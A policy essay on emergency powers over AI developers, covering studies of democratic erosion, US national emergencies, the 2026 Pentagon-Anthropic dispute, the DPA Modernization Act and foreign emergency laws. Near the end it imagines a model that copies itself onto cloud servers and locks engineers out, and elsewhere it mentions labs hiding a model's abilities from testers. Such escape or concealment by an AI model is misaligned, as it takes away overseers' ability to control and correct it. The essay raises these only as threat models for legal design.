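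Posner and Vermeule's confidence also depends on public opinion restraining the president, and a president with sole use of superhuman persuasion and political strategy could get around that restraint. One could therefore agree with them about every past emergency and still worry about one involving AI, although elections restrain the founder of an AI company even less than they restrain a president.

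### What happened to democracies that declared emergencies

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Lührmann and Rooney explained their method in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They measured democracy using assessments from more than 3,000 country experts, which showed 54 cases in which democracy eroded substantially or broke down. They combined these with data on declared emergencies and accounted for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. When an emergency coincided with a significant decline, democracy collapsed in 86 percent of cases.

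The 75 percent figure is a relative increase in risk. If a democracy has a 2 percent chance of starting to erode in an ordinary year, an emergency would raise that to 3.5 percent, so most emergencies would still do no lasting damage. The size of the effect is also uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the increase at 59 percent for the same number of democracies and the same years.

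The figure also does not prove that emergencies cause democratic decline. Leaders who want to weaken democracy have a reason to declare emergencies, and countries in turmoil have more emergencies and more democratic decline. The earlier paper compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* examines emergencies in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies over man-made domestic events were associated with democratic decline, while those over natural disasters were not. An emergency over a dangerous AI system or a defiant developer would be man-made and probably domestic, putting it in the riskier group. Peltz also found less abuse where the high court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government.

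Studies of whether governments obey their own emergency rules are less consistent. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) judged 115 of 853 declarations unlawful, or about 13 percent, and found that autocracies were more likely to break the rules. But *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that during the pandemic, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that stronger rule of law was associated with a higher risk. Perhaps violations are easier to identify where courts and journalists are free. Still, a country cannot assume that its good legal record will keep its emergencies lawful. Constitutional rules do seem to have some effect. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found signs that they constrain even military governments that came to power in a coup.

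The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* looks closely at South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. Hungary has been under overlapping emergencies since 2015, first over migration, then COVID-19, then the war in Ukraine. Its government has often used the powers for unrelated purposes. Because the researchers chose only countries where democracy had declined, their study can show how emergency powers contribute to decline but not how often they do so. They acknowledge that many democracies have come through emergencies intact.

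The essay *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers three ways terrorism might damage democracy: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, and populist politics. It tentatively concludes that the last two matter more than emergency powers.

### How long American emergencies last

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations from 1979 to June 2026. About 47 were still in force at the end of that period, and just over half of those were more than eleven years old.

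| Emergency | Declared | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Iran hostage crisis | November 1979 | Still in force after 46 years |
| Export controls | August 2001 | Still in force after almost 25 years |
| September 11 attacks | September 2001 | Still in force after almost 25 years |
| Hurricane Katrina | September 2005 | Less than two months |
| Southern border | February 2019 | Almost two years, then reinstated in January 2025 |
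| COVID-19 | March 2020 | About three years |
| Energy | January 2025 | Still in force, renewed in January 2026 |

These numbers make American emergency rule look more severe than it is. Most of the emergencies in force support sanctions against foreign governments or groups and have little effect on Americans. By 2019 the Iran emergency remained in force largely because it provided a legal basis for settling who owned the former shah's assets, according to a Congressional Research Service report quoted by the Federation of American Scientists.

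Presidents can still use an old emergency for new purposes. Biden's 2023 AI order relied partly on a 2015 emergency over foreign hacking. The export-control emergency was still in force seven years after Congress passed a permanent export-control law.

Domestic emergencies are a better guide to what might happen with AI, and they have become more common. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026) counts presidential orders that mention an emergency and do not rely on IEEPA. In one year of his second term, Trump issued about as many of these orders as any other president this century issued in four or eight years. Diamond, a lawyer at an environmental law center and a critic of the administration, admits that searching for a word misses some uses of emergency power. The search presumably also counts some orders of little importance.

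Declaring the energy emergency let Trump waive the usual conditions on the Defense Production Act's spending powers. Diamond argues that the declared shortage was a pretext, because the administration was blocking wind power at the same time. According to the Brennan Center's list, Trump expanded the emergency with five determinations under the act on a single day in April 2026.

### What these figures can say about AI

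No government has taken over an AI developer, so the studies include no such case. They suggest, however, that emergencies declared over man-made domestic threats deserve more suspicion than those declared over floods, and that courts and an opposition able to investigate make abuse less likely. A supporter of emergency authority could accept these findings and ask for a power with better oversight.

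The figures on duration apply even less directly. The government did not need to declare a national emergency for any of its main actions against AI developers in 2026, so a researcher who counted only declared emergencies would have missed them all. The United States has also been under at least one declared emergency continuously since November 1979, so the existence of one provides almost no information about the condition of its democracy.

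Leaders who declared emergencies in the past also needed people to carry out their orders. On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-Yeol, declared martial law and told the military to seize the National Assembly and the election commission. The attempt failed overnight, which the Israel Democracy Institute attributes to large public protests, the efforts of parliamentary staff and some hesitation within the security forces. Obedient robots given the same orders would at least not have hesitated. If Forethought is right about loyal AI, historical data may understate the danger from a president with advanced AI.

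The data could also make emergency powers look worse than they are, because they cover what governments did with those powers but not the disasters that quick action prevented. If a dangerous AI system were spreading, waiting for Congress might do far more harm than anything in the dataset, which ends in 2018.

### Judging the events of 2026

Defenders of the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic argue that the president and the defense secretary answer to Congress and the voters for how the country fights, while Anthropic's chief executive does not. That is a good reason for the military to reject a contract it dislikes, but it does not by itself justify forcing the supplier to change the contract or telling other companies to shun it. *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, a critical blog post on Astral Codex Ten, lists canceling the contract among the consequences people expected, and that would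 have been enough to keep a private company out of military decisions. Defenders could answer with a mild form of the fear of private concentration, that the government cannot simply drop a supplier when only a few companies make the best models.

Most of Trump's base applauded the Pentagon, according to Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’*, but Dean Ball, a Republican, called the affair a "death rattle of the old republic". Ball was the main staff drafter of the administration's AI Action Plan, as the Hoover Institution notes, so his criticism is hard to dismiss as partisan. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen (2026) expected consequences well beyond Washington.

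There was little evidence during the year that developers were escaping state control. Anthropic obeyed the June directive, and OpenAI limited a launch because officials asked. The government could easily stop a developer from doing something, but had more difficulty making a developer do something it objected to. This is fairly reassuring for people who mainly fear that a company will escape government control, at least if companies are only as powerful as they were in 2026.

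Someone who mainly fears the president has more evidence. Anthropic's two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons, covered two of the abilities that Forethought thinks could help a leader escape control. A year earlier, Forethought had recommended putting protections into government contracts, partly because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic to get its terms changed, and when that failed, it excluded the company. But one of the two courts ruled against the government.

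Control over releases is harder to judge. When officials and a developer agree that only selected partners may use a model that is very good at hacking, they keep it away from criminals but also create the kind of exclusive access that worries Forethought. Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to a chosen group before the government became involved, so the government did not create this inequality, but it gained influence over who benefits. Outsiders could not tell how much, because the rules of the review were still unpublished in October.

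### What each side would have to show

Supporters of emergency authority need evidence that a developer can get beyond the reach of ordinary orders. It would be strong evidence if a lab hid a model's abilities from government testers or kept running a model after an order to stop. Even by the government's account of June 2026, Anthropic refused a request and then obeyed the order. Supporters also have to explain why officials with the best models would be safer than the founders they replaced, given that the officials may also control an army.

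Their opponents have to show that private companies would refuse unlawful uses when it mattered. Anthropic refused two uses despite the risk to its business, but it is one company and the uses were not clearly unlawful. Opponents also need a way to detect secret loyalties inside a private lab without giving the government the access they fear. And they have to consider that keeping the labs in private hands will not stop a president who can buy obedient AI from whichever company is most willing to sell it, without seizing anything.

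How quickly AI replaces people would affect both arguments. While labs still need engineers and armies still need soldiers, a chief executive or president who attempts a coup has to persuade many people to help. Once AI can do those jobs, it becomes more dangerous either to leave a lab with its chief executive or to give it to the president.

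## How an emergency power could be limited

Congress could let the president act quickly against a dangerous AI developer and still make the power hard to abuse. Much depends on what has to happen before officials can use the power, how long it lasts, whether legislators must approve it, whether a judge can stop it, and who pays for any damage it causes. Current American law sets loose limits on most of these points. A bill in the House would tighten some of them, and some other countries have stricter emergency laws.

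### When the Defense Production Act expires

Trump could invoke the DPA on October 22, three weeks after its old expiry date, because Congress had already extended it from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The extension is one sentence in a stopgap spending law, in Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Trump signed the law on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

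Most of the DPA's powers will end on December 11 unless Congress extends them again. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that senators expected another stopgap funding bill lasting until February or March. That bill would extend the DPA only if it also changed the act's own expiry date.

An expiry date is supposed to make Congress reconsider a power. That works poorly when the renewal is one line in a law that keeps the whole government open, because a member who objects to the DPA can vote against it only by also voting against funding everything else. *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Senate passed the stopgap 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48. It lists several of the programs that the law extended, but not the DPA.

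There is plenty to reconsider in how the Defense Production Act has been used. The October announcement offered up to $150 million to raise gasoline and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) identifies this as Title III money, so the announcement did not involve compulsory orders. The same day, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that money under the act was going to projects with Republican backing. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have turned the act into a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy.

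Letting the Defense Production Act (DPA) expire might not restrain a president much. The Congressional Research Service identifies two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. The United States fought the Gulf War during the first. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush signed an executive order that let officials place compulsory military orders under the Selective Service Act and the industrial mobilization law instead. Those laws let the government seize a plant that refuses an order, which the DPA does not. A lapse could therefore push a president toward harsher powers.

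### Would H.R. 7688 have stopped the Pentagon's threat?

Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 7688, on February 25, 2026. Hegseth had given Anthropic his ultimatum the day before, but the bill would rewrite most of the DPA, so drafting must have begun before the ultimatum. The Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 on March 4, according to the log in wtfvote.us' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would extend the DPA to September 30, 2031. Nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August.

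The Congressional Research Service reads the bill as allowing presidents to use Title I only to address one of three things:

- a national emergency that the president has declared
- a natural disaster that the president has declared under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law
- a public health emergency that the health secretary has determined to exist

The bill's wording may be narrower than this summary suggests. It adds the new condition to the part of Title I that limits government control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market. That part does not apply to ordinary priority orders, so a court might decide that the Pentagon could still send one to a single AI developer without an emergency.

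On either reading, the bill probably would not have stopped Hegseth's threat. If Title I had required an emergency, Trump could have declared one that afternoon or relied on one of the dozens already in force. The government would also have had to show that it was using the power to "address" that emergency. An order to help defend against foreign hackers might fit the 2015 emergency over foreign hacking, but an order to drop a ban on the mass surveillance of Americans would fit it badly. The poor fit would have given Anthropic an extra argument in court, but a threat can pressure a company to comply even if the government might lose the case.

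Another change would have mattered more to Anthropic. Title I now covers orders that the president deems "necessary or appropriate" for national defense, and the bill would delete "or appropriate". Anthropic could then have argued that its help was not necessary, since other developers had accepted the Pentagon's terms. But the president would still decide whether an order was necessary, and a judge might not examine that decision closely.

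The bill would also let officials waive or revise "relevant regulations" to speed up procurement of critical technologies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the bill does not define "relevant". A company's right to insist on its regular terms of sale comes from regulations, so the government might be able to waive the rule Anthropic would have relied on. The bill would raise the maximum fine for disobeying an order from $10,000 to $100,000.

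H.R. 7688 is stricter about the government buying shares in companies. The DPA does not expressly mention such purchases, but in July 2025 the Defense Department used it to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. The bill would prohibit DPA purchases that bring the government's holding in a company to 15 percent or more. Officials would first have to report that the company could not raise the money privately on reasonable terms, and they would have to try to sell the shares as soon as commercially feasible. A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be below the 15 percent limit, but it would not meet the private funding requirement as long as investors were eager to fund the company. These limits would not apply to shares the government acquired under other laws.

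The bill would bar the act's financial support for companies in which the president, the vice president or their close relatives hold at least 20 percent. It would also end the president's ability to waive the conditions on Title III spending during an emergency. In exchange, large Title III purchases would no longer need an act of Congress.

A dashboard would list every action that agencies take under the act. A threat that never becomes an order would not appear on it.

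### Other bills in Congress

Davidson also offered the bill as an amendment to the 2027 defense authorization bill, the annual law on military policy (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). This would be a faster route through Congress, but the amendment would have the same weaknesses.

Another proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted to add language to the bill on containing AI systems after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Containment rules could make an escape less likely, but somebody would still need authority to act if a model escaped.

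The most useful change for H.R. 7688's emergency condition might be to end national emergencies after 30 days unless Congress votes to continue them. Members of both parties have supported bills to do this since 2019, though the bills do not mention AI. A president could still declare an emergency in minutes, but 51 senators or 218 representatives could end it by voting against its continuation. At present, 34 senators are enough to keep an emergency going.

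### Emergency laws in Britain, Canada, the EU and China

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make emergency regulations, which can do almost anything an act of Parliament can, including letting the government requisition or destroy property. To make them, the government must be satisfied that an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, that the need is urgent, and that existing laws may be too slow or too weak. The regulations must be proportionate, and they cannot ban strikes or impose military service. They lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can then make new ones.

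Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 covers four kinds of emergency, each with its own powers and time limit. For example, a public order emergency lasts 30 days and a war emergency 120, unless the government extends it. Ministers need reasonable grounds to believe that no other Canadian law can deal with the situation. Within seven sitting days, they must ask both houses of Parliament to confirm the declaration, and either house can end it. Afterward, the government must set up a public inquiry.

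The government used the act for the first time on February 14, 2022, against truckers and other protesters who had blocked streets in Ottawa and several border crossings. Banks froze protesters' accounts without a court order. The government could also compel tow-truck operators to remove vehicles in return for reasonable compensation. This resembles compelling an AI developer, on a smaller scale. The House of Commons confirmed the declaration a week later by 185 votes to 151. The government ended the emergency on February 23, while the Senate was still debating it.

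The later reviews disagreed about whether the government had met the act's high threshold. The public inquiry concluded in 2023 that it had. In January 2024 a Federal Court judge ruled that the declaration had been unreasonable, partly because the police already had other legal powers, and that some of the measures had violated protesters' rights. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in January 2026. The first judgment came 23 months after the emergency ended, too late to help anyone whose account the banks had frozen, but it gave future governments a reason to take the threshold seriously.

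The European Union's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, is much milder. When a crisis severely disrupts the single market, the Council, which represents national governments, can activate an emergency mode for up to six months. The European Commission can then ask companies to prioritize certain orders. Companies can decline, so the final law calls these "requests" instead of the "priority-rated orders" the Commission originally proposed. A company that accepts must put the request ahead of its other contracts. The law does not cover semiconductors, which have their own crisis rules under the EU's Chips Act.

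China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 gives the government the most power. The Standing Committee of the national legislature decides on mobilization when the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is threatened. If the threat is direct and immediate, the State Council and the Central Military Commission can act before the committee decides, while reporting to it. Officials can then requisition private equipment and facilities. Men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 generally have a duty to perform defense service, so the government could probably make AI engineers keep working, which would be very difficult in the United States.

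| Law | Trigger | Duration | Compensation | Legislative approval | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: DPA, Title I | The president deems an order necessary or appropriate for defense | No general limit on orders; the act expires December 11, 2026 | The buyer pays for the order; the act promises displaced customers nothing | None for each use | Possible, but there are few modern rulings |
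| US: Title I under H.R. 7688 | As above without "or appropriate"; a declared emergency for at least some uses | One year plus 180 days for control of a civilian market; the act expires in 2031 | Largely unchanged | None for each use | Unchanged |
| Britain | Threat of serious damage, with an urgent need | 30 days, then new regulations | Ministers decide whether to provide it | Both houses, within seven days of presentation | Courts can strike down regulations, including on human rights grounds |
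| Canada | A national emergency that no other law can handle | 30 to 120 days, depending on the kind; extendable | Reasonable compensation for losses | Both houses must confirm | Yes, and courts ruled against the 2022 declaration |
| EU | A crisis that severely disrupts the single market | Six months, extendable | A fair price | National governments in the Council; no vote in the European Parliament | EU courts |
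| China | Threat to sovereignty, unity, territory or security | No fixed limit | For direct losses and unreturned property | Standing Committee, afterward if the threat is immediate | Very limited; the law on suing officials excludes acts of national defense |

Congress could not copy Canada in letting a single house cancel the executive's action, because that would violate the Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha*. The British approach is easier to adapt, because Congress can write a power that expires unless a new law extends it.

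### A model out of control

In one hypothetical emergency, an American AI developer discovers at midnight on a Saturday that one of its models has copied itself onto servers at two cloud companies and locked the engineers out. Power companies report intrusions, and officials think they have eight hours to act. The developer's executives cannot agree whether to shut everything down, and the cloud companies do not want to disconnect thousands of other customers.

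Officials would probably start by asking the company for help, and might get it. If the company refused, current law would be poorly suited to the emergency. A DPA priority order obtains goods and services, and even the fastest one gives the company six hours to accept or reject it. An export-control letter can take effect at once, but it restricts access by foreigners and does not order a company to switch off a machine. The EU's requests have the same weakness as the priority order, since obtaining more computing would not help in this emergency.

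**Trigger.** Limiting the power to a list of approved emergencies would cause little delay if the president could declare one of them. The British definition of an emergency would also work, because it covers disruption of energy supplies and communications. Canada could treat the escape as an accident, which its law includes among public welfare emergencies, but ministers would first have to consult the affected provinces.

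It is harder to decide how certain officials need to be. Suppose an unnecessary shutdown would cost $200 million, while a model that was really out of control would do $50 billion of damage unless officials stopped it. If a shutdown always works, it is worth ordering once the chance of a real escape exceeds

$200 million / $50 billion = 0.4 percent.

At exactly that level, 249 of every 250 shutdowns would be false alarms. A law for this situation therefore needs a low standard of evidence for stopping a model. That standard would be far too low to justify taking over a company, so Congress could require stronger evidence for anything beyond a temporary stop.

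**Duration.** Under a 72-hour limit, officials could still act immediately and would have three days to ask for more time. But a time limit would not undo the copying of model weights, so it would need to come with a rule on what officials may take. For example, they might be allowed to disconnect servers and preserve a sealed copy as evidence, but not to run the model for the government's own purposes.

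**Legislative approval.** Requiring approval in advance would defeat the purpose, because Congress could not debate and vote before morning. The law could instead require Congress to approve any extension. That would not delay action that night, and officials who wanted to keep control for weeks would have to explain themselves in public.

**Court review.** A judge could hardly evaluate the technical evidence within a few hours in an emergency. American surveillance law handles this problem by letting the attorney general authorize the emergency wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent and then apply to a special court within seven days. If the court refuses, the government generally cannot use what it learned. A similar rule for AI could require officials to reconnect the servers and destroy any copied weights if a judge found the shutdown unjustified.

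**Compensation.** The government can pay developers after an emergency, but the rule on payment would affect how soon they report one. A developer that expects to lose $200 million in a false alarm has a reason to keep quiet for a few more hours. A promise to cover such losses would encourage early warnings, but if it also covered escapes caused by carelessness, developers would have less reason to prevent them. Congress could pay for false alarms that a developer reported promptly and leave careless developers to bear their own losses.

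A power limited to stopping a model would have been useless to the Pentagon in February 2026, because it could not have made Anthropic supply anything. Such a power could still be abused, as the dispute over the Commerce Department's June directive to Anthropic suggests. If officials had been required to show a judge their evidence for that directive within seven days, they would have had to do so by June 19, eleven days before they lifted it.
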